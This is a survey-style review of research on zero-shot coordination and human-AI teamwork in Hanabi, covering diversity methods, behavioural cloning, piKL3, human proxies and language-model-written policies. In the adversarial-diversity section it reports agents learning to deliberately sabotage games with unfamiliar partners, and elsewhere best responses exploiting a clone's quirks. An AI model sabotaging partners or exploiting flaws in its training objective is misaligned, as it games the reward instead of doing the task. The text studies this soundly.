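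Trajectory Diversity, or TrajeDi, rewards variety directly. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train a population $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and its best response $\beta$ together, to maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big[J(\beta,\pi_i)+J(\pi_i,\pi_i)\big]+J(\beta,\beta)+\alpha\,D(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n).$$

The last term, with weight $\alpha$, is larger when the policies produce more distinct games. An adjustable setting controls whether $D$ compares moves over shorter or longer stretches of a game. Without it, policies could get the full bonus by differing in one trivial move.

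Lupu and colleagues tested this in a game in which one player picks a row of a table and the other picks a column. Ten of the combinations pay the full point. The first column pays it with either of two rows and every other winning column with only one, so the first column is the sensible choice for strangers. Agents trained as best responses to diverse populations of two agents reliably found it. Those trained as best responses to ordinary populations did barely better than chance when paired with each other.

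In Hanabi, the gain was smaller. In a longer paper with the same title, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) started with other-play agents that averaged 23.65 in cross-play. Training a best response to a pool of these agents left the score at 23.66, and adding the diversity bonus raised it to 24.09. According to Lucas and Allen, the experiment used altered rules to keep the computation manageable, so these scores aren't comparable with others.

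### Hidden intents

Lucas and Allen's own method, Any-Play, gets its variety from a single agent. At the start of each training game, one player, the specializer, receives a random number called its intent. The other, the accommodator, doesn't see the number and has to work it out from the specializer's play. Both earn the reward

$$R=R_{\text{game}}+\lambda\log q(z\mid o),$$

where $q(z\mid o)$ is the probability that the accommodator gives to the true intent $z$ after observing $o$, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The specializer therefore learns a recognizably different style for each intent, and the accommodator learns to play with all of them. Only the accommodator plays in the tests.

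In the pet game, the method worked perfectly only with four intents. Alice has four possible moves, so each move tells Bob one intent and she can't also use the lamp to signal which pet it is. Bob learns to trust only what he sees when she removes the barrier. With two, three, five or six intents, separately trained pairs still developed some incompatible codes, and a designer who didn't already know the answer would have had no obvious reason to pick four.

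For Hanabi, Lucas and Allen used 16 or 64 intents and tested 128 agents from nine training methods. Here are four of the nine:

| Training method | Self-play | Same method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |

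Any-Play did best with partners from other methods, though only by about a point. Surprisingly, off-belief learning came last on that measure. But most of the pool came from closely related methods, and 74 of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen borrowed from earlier work used SAD. Doing well with this pool therefore mostly means coping with self-play codes, which people don't use. Off-belief agents score about 16 with Clone Bot, which imitates human players, so an agent can score low with the pool and still do much better with human-like partners.

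### Partners trained to be different

Adversarial diversity trains each new agent to be incompatible with an existing one, called the repulser. The obvious method is to reward the agent for scoring well with copies of itself and badly with the repulser. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) shows that such an agent learns to sabotage the game when it recognizes that its partner isn't a copy of itself. With its repulser, it played cards it knew were unplayable an average of 1 to 2.5 times a game. An agent that practises with such a partner learns nothing about unfamiliar conventions.

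Their method, ADVERSITY, prevents this by hiding the partner's identity, using the fictitious copies of the game from off-belief learning. On most turns the copy works as before, but on at most a quarter of them the program treats all past moves as if the repulser had made them, lets the repulser reply, and counts points gained as points lost. Because the program chooses at random on every turn, the agent can't tell which partner comes next, so it can't save its bad moves for the repulser. It can still lower the repulser's score by giving hints that the repulser will misread.

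Agents that trained against Rank Bot learned to point out playable cards by colour instead of rank. They averaged 24.22 with their own copies and 24.09 with agents from other runs, but only 1.94 with Rank Bot. Sabotage fell to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. However, the method takes a lot of compute, and agents from separate runs don't always play well together. Those trained against an off-belief repulser averaged only 8.33 with agents from other runs.

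*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that hiding the partner's identity doesn't rule out sabotage. In its counterexample, the game has a single observation, so agents can't recognize a stranger. Agents trained with existing methods still choose moves that slightly lower their own pair's score because those moves harm other partners much more. With the paper's alternative, agents choose moves that do worse with other partners only when those moves help their own pair.

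### Why variety may miss people

Even a skilled, sincere and unusual partner can play nothing like a person. Cui and colleagues paired Clone Bot with four ADVERSITY agents, one for each repulser, and the teams averaged 9.76, 7.65, 4.88 and 2.23 points. An ordinary off-belief agent scored 15.90. The agent that scored 4.88 had trained to be incompatible with Clone Bot, but the other three had no such goal and still ended up playing very differently from it.

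This shouldn't be surprising, because Hanabi allows a vast number of conventions and people use only a few of them. Rewarding agents for differing from each other makes the population more varied, but nothing moves any of them towards the conventions people use.

Some of the variety may also be irrelevant. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives the example of two Overcooked cooks who do the same job but take different routes across the kitchen. A statistical measure counts these as different behaviours, though a partner hardly needs to tell them apart. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) argues that in some games, maximizing adversarial diversity can never produce the partners that would make an agent most robust.

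Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, tested the assumption behind all this work, that training with more diverse partners helps an agent coordinate with strangers. In Overcooked, they generated the most behaviourally diverse population of any method they compared, but the agent trained with it coordinated worse with strangers. None of the diversity measures they tried was a good predictor of how well an agent would do.

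### Copying human moves

Records of human games show directly which conventions people use. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded moves by minimizing

$$-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid\tau^i_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the move that the person made after history $\tau^i_t$. The sum is small when the policy gives high probability to what people did.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained a clone of human players on about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena. They used every game from a certain period, however well it was played, and shuffled the colours during training, as in other-play. The clone predicted 64% of the moves in games it hadn't seen. Several moves are often reasonable, so this result is better than it may sound.

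The clone averaged 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself, while the games it learned from averaged 15.88. The clone always plays the move it predicts is most likely, which filters out many of the occasional blunders individual players make.

Clones of stronger players, by contrast, scored lower than the players themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues cloned hanab.live players who follow the H-Group conventions and average 23.09 points in two-player games. Their two clones averaged only about 19.6 and 19.0. The clones usually played well, but lost all three lives in 11% and 18% of games. In three-player games, those rates were 76% and 66%.

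Clones collapse like this because they learn only about positions that people reach. A small mistake can lead to a position that the records hardly cover, where the clone's next prediction is less reliable, and another mistake takes the game further from the recorded positions. If a clone has a 1% chance of making such a mistake each turn, the chance of at least one over the 66 turns of a typical two-player game is about 48%. Good players' games also contain few examples of how to recover. The lowest score in the hanab.live data is 1, which suggests that the data contain no games that ended in a third failed play.

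### Best responses that exploit the clone

A designer can train an agent to play with a clone of human players instead of using the clone as the agent. The clone stays fixed while reinforcement learning finds the policy that scores highest with it. If the clone were a perfect model of people, this would be the ideal way to prepare an agent to play with them.

An imperfect clone may play worse than the people it represents, so an agent that trains with it doesn't learn to make full use of a strong partner. The clone also responds arbitrarily to moves that people never make, and reinforcement learning is good at finding the responses that happen to help.

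Suppose no player in the records ever names the same colour twice in a row, but the clone's network happens to respond to a repeated colour by playing its newest card. The agent could then learn to repeat a colour whenever that card is playable. This would raise its score in training but mean nothing to a person. The repeated colour would again be a private code, although only the agent would have learned it.

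Hu and colleagues saw a sign of this in their own best response, which averaged 23.19 with a clone that scored only 19.72 with its own copy. They thought 23.19 was suspiciously high with such a weak partner. But the clone would score higher with a better player than with its own copy anyway, so the figure alone doesn't prove that the agent was exploiting the clone's errors.

### Search that stays close to human play

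One remedy is to let an agent improve on the clone but make it pay for departing from human habits. A search method called piKL, from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, does this with the formula

$$P(a)\propto\pi_{\text{anchor}}(a\mid\tau^i)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(\tau^i,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

The anchor policy $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$ is usually the clone, and gives the probability that a person would choose action $a$. The value $Q(\tau^i,a)$ is the search's estimate of the score after that action. A larger weight $\lambda$ keeps the agent closer to the anchor and gives $Q$ less influence. With a uniformly random anchor, this would be the formula for entropy regularization, which pulls the agent towards random play, whereas piKL pulls it towards human play.

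In a cooperative game, an agent can simply take the action with the highest probability, which is the one that maximizes

$$Q(\tau^i,a)+\lambda\log\pi_{\text{anchor}}(a\mid\tau^i).$$

Suppose an agent is choosing between three hints. People nearly always name a rank in this position, sometimes name red, and hardly ever name white. The search, however, expects the white hint to lead to the best final score. The last three columns give the total for different weights, using natural logarithms:

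| Hint | Human probability | Expected score | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0.70 | 18.0 | 17.96 | 17.82 | **17.29** |
| Red | 0.25 | 18.6 | 18.46 | **17.91** | 15.83 |
| White | 0.05 | 19.0 | **18.70** | 17.50 | 13.01 |

With a weight of 0.1, the agent gives the white hint. With 0.5, it gives the red hint, which is less unusual and still better than the rank hint by the search's estimate. With 2, it does what most people would do.

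If people choose one move ten times as often as another, the formula makes the agent prefer the rarer move only when it is worth over $\lambda\ln10$ more points. That is about 0.23 points when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 4.6 points when it is 2. With a high $\lambda$, the agent therefore follows the anchor in most decisions but can still avoid a move that would lose the game.

### The three stages of piKL3

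Hu and colleagues used this idea three times in a system called piKL3, with a different weight for each purpose.

**Better models of people.** The first stage replaces the clone with a stronger practice partner. Two copies of the clone play together, choosing moves by piKL search with the original clone as the anchor. Each player draws its own weight from ranges centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10, so the games include different levels of skill. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 games on 500 graphics cards over 42 hours and trained a new policy to imitate them. The policy receives the centre of the range as an input, which lets a designer set its strength.

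This policy averaged 21.81 points with its own copy when set for a weight of 10 and 22.66 when set for a weight of 1, compared with 19.72 for the original clone. The search assumes that the partner plays without searching, which isn't true when both players search. Hu and colleagues argue that the resulting error is small because both players stay close to the same clone.

**A human-like best response.** The second stage trains an agent to play with the new partner, whose strength varies from game to game. It uses Q-learning, but chooses actions by

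$$\arg\max_a\left[Q(\tau^i,a)+\lambda\log\pi_{\text{BC}}(a\mid\tau^i)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the original clone and $\lambda$ is only 0.1. This mostly settles close decisions in favour of what people do, so the agent has less reason to pursue tiny gains from odd moves that a real person might not understand. The agent averaged between 22.99 and 23.34 with its practice partner, depending on the partner's strength.

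**Search during play.** Human partners will still create positions that the agent never saw in training, where its network may choose a terrible move. In the third stage, the agent runs piKL search before each move, with the second-stage policy as the anchor and a high weight of 2. Looking a few turns ahead often reveals that a move would lose a life.

piKL3 estimates the agent's hidden cards with a neural network instead of SPARTA's exact calculation, because the network works better when people don't play exactly as the model predicts.

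### piKL3 with strangers

Hu and colleagues tested piKL3 with 56 volunteers recruited through Reddit, Board Game Arena's forum, Twitter, Facebook advertisements and two Discord channels for Hanabi enthusiasts. In a session of up to an hour, each volunteer played with piKL3, with the ordinary best response to a clone and with a human expert, in random order. Each received a gift card worth $40 or $80. The experts came from a well-known Discord group and had all played for more than 500 hours.

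The players couldn't chat, and everyone had a random username. The agents paused before moving, for longer when the decision was close, so that their speed wouldn't give them away. A lost game counted as 0. The table gives average scores and standard errors, by the volunteers' own description of their skill:

| Volunteers | With an expert | With the best response to a clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
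| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperformed human experts at playing with strangers. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. piKL3's lead of 2.64 points is about 1.4 times its standard error if we treat the two averages as independent. The same volunteers played with both partners, so a paired comparison might give a clearer answer, but Hu and colleagues don't report one.

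The experiment gives no reason to prefer piKL3 to the much simpler best response. The difference between them is less than half a point, and most of it comes from the two newcomers. Without the newcomers, the averages would be 17.44 and 17.35.

The experts averaged 23.14 with volunteers who were also experts, but only 9.12 with beginners. Experienced players have largely settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which makes them predictable to one another. They seem to depend on those conventions so heavily that, like self-play agents, they have serious trouble with an unfamiliar partner. Hu and colleagues add that many experts mostly play with people they know, and that the two-player game isn't their favourite version.

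When paired with expert volunteers, both agents did worse than the human experts did. This may be partly because the agents' training data came from Board Game Arena, and expert players tend to use other sites.

### Repeated games with experts

For the second experiment, Hu and colleagues recruited experts to play up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. This time the players knew which agent they were playing with. They earned $0.60 for every point and nothing for a lost game.

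Over 113 games, piKL3 averaged 22.23 points (standard error 0.52), and 31.9% of its games were perfect. The best response averaged 21.21 points over 111 games (standard error 0.59), and 22.5% of its games were perfect. If the agents were equally good, a difference in average score this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time ($p=0.097$), and a difference in the share of perfect games this large would arise about 6% of the time ($p=0.058$).

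These results favour piKL3 but aren't conclusive. Hu and colleagues didn't have the budget to test its three stages separately, so it's unclear which of them helped. The experts' higher scores in this experiment don't show that they learned to work with the agents over several games, because the players, their pay and what they knew about their partner all differed from the first experiment.

Neither experiment included an agent trained without human data. Hu and colleagues thought the comparison would be unfair, since such agents score about 16 with a clone and theirs score about 23. But their agents trained with a clone or started from one, so these scores can't measure how much human data helps an agent play with people.

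### Building human proxies

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built human proxies, agents that stand in for people when researchers test other agents. Their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) has two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games. The hanab.live data used to build them cover 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games.

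A plain clone would make a poor test partner, because its collapses would ruin games that the other agent had played well. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore start from a clone and train it further through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the clone. They call the method human-data-regularized independent PPO, or HDR-IPPO, and it follows similar work on Diplomacy and driving. Training minimizes

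$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\sum_a\pi_{\text{BC}}(a\mid\tau^i)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{BC}}(a\mid\tau^i)}{\pi(a\mid\tau^i)}.$$

The first term is PPO's usual loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clone $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ and the new policy $\pi$, which is zero when the two policies agree. If the clone is equally likely to give either of two hints and the new policy chooses between them 60% to 40%, the divergence is 0.02. If the new policy's split is 99% to 1%, the divergence is 1.6.

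This penalty mainly discourages the agent from dropping moves that people often make, and is smaller for adding new ones. If the agent gives a 10% probability to a move the clone never makes, and scales the clone's probabilities for all other moves down by 10%, the divergence is only about 0.1. piKL's formula would give the same move zero probability, however high its estimated value.

The further training greatly reduced the number of lost games:

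| Proxy | Self-play score | Gain over the clone | Lost games: clone | Lost games: proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player, first | 22.55 | 3.0 | 11.42% | 0.10% |
| Two-player, second | 22.97 | 4.0 | 17.70% | 0.04% |
| Three-player, first | 20.88 | 15.7 | 75.82% | 0.34% |
| Three-player, second | 21.21 | 13.9 | 66.02% | 0.20% |

Almost all the improvement comes from losing fewer games. With lost games excluded, the second two-player clone averaged about 23.0 points, the same as its proxy. The clone already played well in familiar positions, and self-play trained it to avoid losing in unfamiliar ones.

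### Do the proxies play like people?

Because self-play produces private codes, Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways whether the proxies had kept the human conventions. First they paired the proxies with the original clones. These mixed teams scored much better than teams of clones alone, which suggests that the proxies and clones still shared conventions. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies.

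On human games held back from training, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points below the clones' rates. The person's move was among the proxies' two most likely choices 82% of the time. The three-player proxies matched 43% and 44% of moves.

The proxies also resembled people on two measures of style. Players in the two-player records gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they had a token to spend, and the proxies did so on 45% and 48%. The proxies also had about as much information as people did about the cards they played. Dizdarević and colleagues checked one complete game move by move and found that the proxy pair followed the H-Group conventions on 88% of turns. Most of the lapses looked like human ones, such as applying a convention in the wrong situation, though the pair also failed three times to play a blue 3 after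 a hint to play it.

The prediction test is the most informative of these. The training penalty already kept the proxies close to the clones, so good teamwork between them partly results from how Dizdarević and colleagues built the proxies. The style measures are coarse, since two groups could give hints equally often but mean different things by them.

The checks also give little evidence of how the proxies treat a partner who doesn't know the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the proxies use a game's whole history, so they can respond to signs that a partner plays differently. But every human game in the training data followed the conventions, so the data had no examples of how people handle such a partner. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the real test would be games between proxies and people, which they hadn't yet run.

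### Training without the penalty

To test whether the penalty was necessary, Dizdarević and colleagues repeated the training from the same clones without it. The agents quickly lost the ability to play and recovered only slowly. A three-player agent ended with 3.99 points in self-play and 6.93 with the proxies. These poor results were partly due to the other settings, which the researchers had chosen for training with the penalty.

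A longer study of the two-player game gives a fairer comparison. All its agents started from one clone, which averaged 19.53 in self-play, and trained for 20 billion turns with different penalty weights. Each then played 5,000 games with its own copy:

| Penalty weight | Perfect games | Lost games | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57.1% |
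| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.50 | 1,280 | 21 | 66.3% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

The clone predicted 67.4% of human moves. Without the penalty, the agent never lost a game and scored well above the clone in self-play, but it predicted less than half as many human moves as the clone. This agent and the one with a weight of 0.01 both did badly when paired with the clone. Both had learned human conventions at the start and replaced them with others during self-play. Starting from human play therefore doesn't keep an agent close to it, at least over training this long.

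Too strong a penalty caused the opposite problem. The agent with a weight of 0.70 played much like the clone and kept some of its tendency to collapse. A weight of 0.13 gave the highest average score, 23.42, and a weight of 0.20 gave the highest number of perfect games. Someone using self-play scores alone would find roughly the right range in this case, but would also rate the agent with no penalty above the clone.

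### When human games are scarce

All these results depend on large collections of games, which few other tasks can offer. Dizdarević and colleagues kept most of their data private and released only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, to encourage methods that need less. They used 1,000 games of each kind to train several agents of their own and the rest to choose between versions. In two-player games, the agents predicted human moves as follows:

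| Training method | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Cloning, full dataset | 67% |
| Cloning, 1,000 games | 46% |
| HDR-IPPO, 1,000 games | 40% |
| Best response to a clone, 1,000 games | 25% |

Penalizing an agent for departing from the clone's policy helps less when the clone predicts people poorly. With so little data, the clone is wrong about more than half of human moves, and HDR-IPPO stays close to it. The best response to the clone moves away from human play altogether, and its three-player version predicted only 7% of human moves.

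An agent that predicts human moves poorly may still be a good partner, because it has to respond well to those moves and needn't make the same ones. With the two-player proxies, the best response scored highest of the three agents trained on the small dataset, but lower than off-belief learning, which uses no human games.

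## Can an agent be told which conventions to use?

The H-Group publishes its conventions in a guide, so the hanab.live players whose games Dizdarević and colleagues collected didn't have to work them out from records of play. An agent that could follow the guide might need far fewer human games, or none.

### What changes when players agree in advance

*Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) gives the example of a convention to discard unidentified cards from oldest to newest. The reverse order would be just as predictable, so two strangers can't be sure of choosing the same order unless they have read the same guide.

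Two people who use the same guide have agreed on their conventions before the game starts, so they won't have learned opposite ones. They may still misapply a convention, because they have to remember the rules and recognise which one applies. They also have to settle whatever the guide leaves open, such as which of two permitted hints to give first.

Zero-shot coordination rules out agreeing on conventions beforehand, but Chirra and colleagues point out that people often do this. Before a casual game of football, for example, teammates may decide who will play in goal. In Chirra and colleagues' version of the problem, designers can give their agents the same written conventions, but the agents still can't train together.

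### Steering training with an instruction

*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) introduced InstructRL, an early method that uses a language model to bring a written instruction into reinforcement learning. Hu and Sadigh first tried it in a small game. Alice sees which of five balls are worth 1 point and which are worth −1, but she can only say a number from 1 to 5. Bob, who can't see the values, takes a ball or ends the game. Any ball he takes is worth −1 from then on.

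Many codes linking Alice's numbers to Bob's choices work equally well, and ordinary Q-learning found some very odd ones. Hu and Sadigh then instructed Bob, "I should select the same number as my partner". In all ten runs, he learned to take the ball Alice named and to stop when she repeated a number. The instruction didn't mention stopping, so the agents learned that part from the rewards.

As in the second stage of piKL3, the agent adds $\lambda$ times each action's log probability to that action's estimated value and takes the action with the highest total. The probabilities come from a language model given the instruction, instead of from a clone of human players. For Hanabi, the model was GPT-3.5, and its prompt contained the instruction, a description of the partner's last move and a yes-or-no question about one possible action. The prompt did not include the rules or the cards.

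Each "yes" made an action $e$ times as likely as a "no", so a "yes" added exactly $\lambda$ more points to the total than a "no". Hu and Sadigh started with $\lambda=0.15$ and halved it repeatedly until it was below 0.01. A bonus this small can't make an agent accept a much worse move, but it can decide between two codes that are about equally good. Once both players use a code, ordinary rewards should keep them using it.

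One instruction was to play cards whose colour the partner had named, and the other was to play cards whose rank the partner had named. Training began from a level 1 off-belief agent, which uses both kinds of hint. The trained agents averaged 23.78 and 23.92 points with copies of themselves and almost the same with agents from other runs, and each relied mainly on the kind of hint in its instruction. With a simpler instruction, GPT-3.5 answered about 3% of the questions wrongly, but the resulting agents still played well with those trained on the original instruction.

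Ten people then played one game with each of three partners, in random order:

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agent without an instruction | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden from the person | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown to the person | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

InstructRL's contribution was to produce an agent whose play a person could learn by reading a sentence. Training the agent with an instruction didn't help people who hadn't read it, but telling people the instruction raised the average score by about 11 points, a large effect even for such a small experiment.

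Hu and Sadigh also tried adding the instruction to a finished Q-learning agent without further training. At best, this raised its score with the colour-instructed agent from 21.86 to 22.04, and it made the agent play worse with copies of itself. The agent therefore couldn't switch conventions for a new partner just by being given an instruction.

### Conventions written by hand

InstructRL's language model used only the partner's last move, which is too little information for most H-Group conventions. Whether a hint means "play" or "save" depends on which cards earlier hints have touched, and a finesse also depends on which cards other players hold.

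Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024), in *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi*, added actions based on H-Group conventions to the agent's usual ones. The agent learned when to choose them through reinforcement learning. This method can handle more complicated rules, but Chirra and colleagues object that somebody must first program the logic of each convention.

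Programmers can also disagree about what a named convention means. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) steers one agent in a pair towards either "5 Save" or "The Chop". It describes The Chop as discarding the newest unhinted card, whereas the H-Group's chop is the oldest unhinted card. Two agents following these different definitions would try to protect different cards.

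### Language models as players

A language model can read the guide itself and choose every move. Dizdarević and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1, pairing it with their human proxies. One version received only a description of the current position, and the other also received a description of the H-Group conventions:

| Players | Without conventions | With conventions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.43 | 9.91 |
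| 3 | 14.38 | 14.62 |

The text nearly doubled the two-player score, but at least half the games in both versions scored 0. Its effect in three-player games was too small to distinguish from chance in a test of only 100 games.

Much of the difficulty lies in playing Hanabi at all. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies, with ten games for each team size. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points under partial scoring. Written advice appears to help only models that can apply it. A richer prompt listed what each card could still be, gave general strategy advice and asked the model to calculate probabilities. It improved the scores of nearly all the models trained to reason at length before answering, but lowered the scores of all but one of the others. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost about 4 points on average.

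The models also had trouble keeping track of the game. When four of the best models had to keep their own notes about the cards instead of receiving an updated list, their average scores fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points.

Mixed teams did better than one might expect from earlier self-play agents. Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points when playing with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pair of models, but the result suggests that weak play limited these teams more than conflicting conventions did.

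Language models can still invent private codes. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave several models the pet game, in which Alice can signal with a lamp or give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that either code would be arbitrary, then chose "on" to mean cat. Its partner, GPT-5.2, concluded that "on" naturally meant dog.

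The models did worse when they were told that they were playing with an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from paying to show the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%. It usually turned the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

A different kind of instruction did help. Hayler and colleagues gave all the models the same general principles for coordinating, but no code for this game. The models then consistently chose to show the animal, which guaranteed 5 points. Agents can therefore benefit from agreeing on how to handle uncertainty even if they haven't agreed on what any signal means.

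### Writing a player as a program

Hayler and colleagues also had models write complete policies as computer code in a single attempt, and found that separately written policies often clashed. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues tried this with newer models and let them revise their work. They use the term "coding agent" for a language model combined with software that lets it edit and run code.

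Each run starts in a workspace containing only the rules of Hanabi, a template for the policy and tools for testing it. The language model writes a policy, has it play with a copy of itself, studies the results and makes changes. It records why it made each change and whether it kept the change. Within two hours, it submits the version it expects to do best with separately written partners, which may not be the one with the highest self-play score. The finished program plays without consulting the model.

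The model has no access to the internet or to policies from other runs. Chirra and colleagues also word the task differently in each run, so that agreement can't depend on an identical prompt.

In the version with written conventions, the workspace also contains the H-Group's guide to its introductory Level 1 conventions, with worked examples. According to the task description, every partner has received the same guide, but partners may still differ in how they break ties or how much risk they take.

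One program by GPT-6 Astra turns the guide into code. When its partner gives a hint, the program lists the cards the hint could indicate if it were a play hint and those it could indicate if it were a save hint. It then combines both lists with the hint's literal content. If later events rule out this interpretation, the program goes back to the literal information.

Programs written without the guide can also account for misunderstandings. One by Claude Fable 5.1 gives less weight to its inferences about its partner's intentions after the team loses a life on a card it had marked as playable. After two such mistakes, it relies on the literal meaning of the hints. An off-belief agent never adjusts in this way during a game.

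### Scores with and without the guide

Chirra and colleagues ran each model six times with the guide and six times without it. They tested the programs with two kinds of outside partner. The AH2AC2 bots learned from human games on hanab.live, while the Will-Hanabi bot is a hand-written program, set to follow the Level 1 conventions. All games used two players and strict scoring:

| Model | Guide | Self-play | Cross-play | AH2AC2 bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
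|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 18.59 | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 20.00 | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 20.05 | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
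| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

The guide greatly improved scores with the Will-Hanabi bot. Fable's programs rose from 14.87 to 20.25 points, close to the 21.05 that the bot averages with a copy of itself. GPT-5.6 Sol gained more than 11 points, even though its self-play score fell by more than 3.

With the AH2AC2 bots, the guide raised two models' scores and lowered the other two. Fable lost 1.17 points, about one and a half times the standard error of the difference. The bots' developers combined conventions from different parts of the H-Group's collection, so a program that interprets hints using only Level 1 may misread some of theirs. Chirra and colleagues report a self-play score of 23.80 for the AH2AC2 bots, about a point above the figures in the original paper, so scores from the two papers may not be directly comparable.

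Three weaker models did much worse in self-play when they had the guide. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 16.80 to 11.47, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 13.82 to 1.54. But Sonnet's score with the Will-Hanabi bot rose from 6.02 to 12.79. Sonnet seems to have learned enough of the conventions to benefit from a partner that used them properly, but not enough to use them well itself.

The guide also led the programs to use the finesse, a convention they almost never used without it. In three-player games, a chance for a simple finesse came up on less than half a percent of turns. Without the guide, GPT-6 Astra's programs gave the necessary hint in 0.35% of these cases, and their teammates never completed the finesse. With the guide, they gave the hint in 43% of cases and completed the finesse in 32%. The Will-Hanabi bot completed it in 48%.

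Revision helped some models more than others. Without the guide, GPT-6 Astra's cross-play score was 18.91 when it wrote the program in a single attempt and 19.43 after two hours of testing. GPT-5.6 Sol's cross-play score rose from 15.66 to 18.74, but its self-play score rose more, from 17.45 to 21.93, which widened the gap between the two from 1.8 to 3.2 points. Testing a program only with its own copy may introduce private conventions, even when the model is trying to avoid them. With the guide, Sol's gap was only 0.3 points.

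### Training a network to follow the program

Even the best programs scored 2 or 3 points less in self-play than neural networks trained for billions of turns. Chirra and colleagues suspect it is hard to write code that draws the right conclusions from a long history of moves. Neural networks can learn to do this, but ordinary self-play offers no way to give them a written convention.

Their hybrid method trains a network through self-play and adds a penalty for departing from the program:

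$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hybrid}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\log\pi_\theta^i(a^i_{t,\text{code}}\mid\tau_t^i)\right].$$

The first term is the self-play loss, from independent PPO with a high entropy bonus. In the second, $a^i_{t,\text{code}}$ is the move the program would make after the same history. With $\lambda=0.2$, the penalty on a turn is about 0.14 if the network gives that move a 50% probability and about 0.60 if the probability is 5%. The network can therefore choose a different move when it leads to a sufficiently better result.

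This resembles the penalty that kept the human proxies close to a clone, but a program, unlike a clone, can apply its rules to any position the network reaches. The expectation in the formula is over the network's own games, so the network trains on the program's advice for the positions that occur in them.

The hybrids used programs written with the guide:

| Program behind the hybrid | Self-play | Cross-play | AH2AC2 bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
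|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

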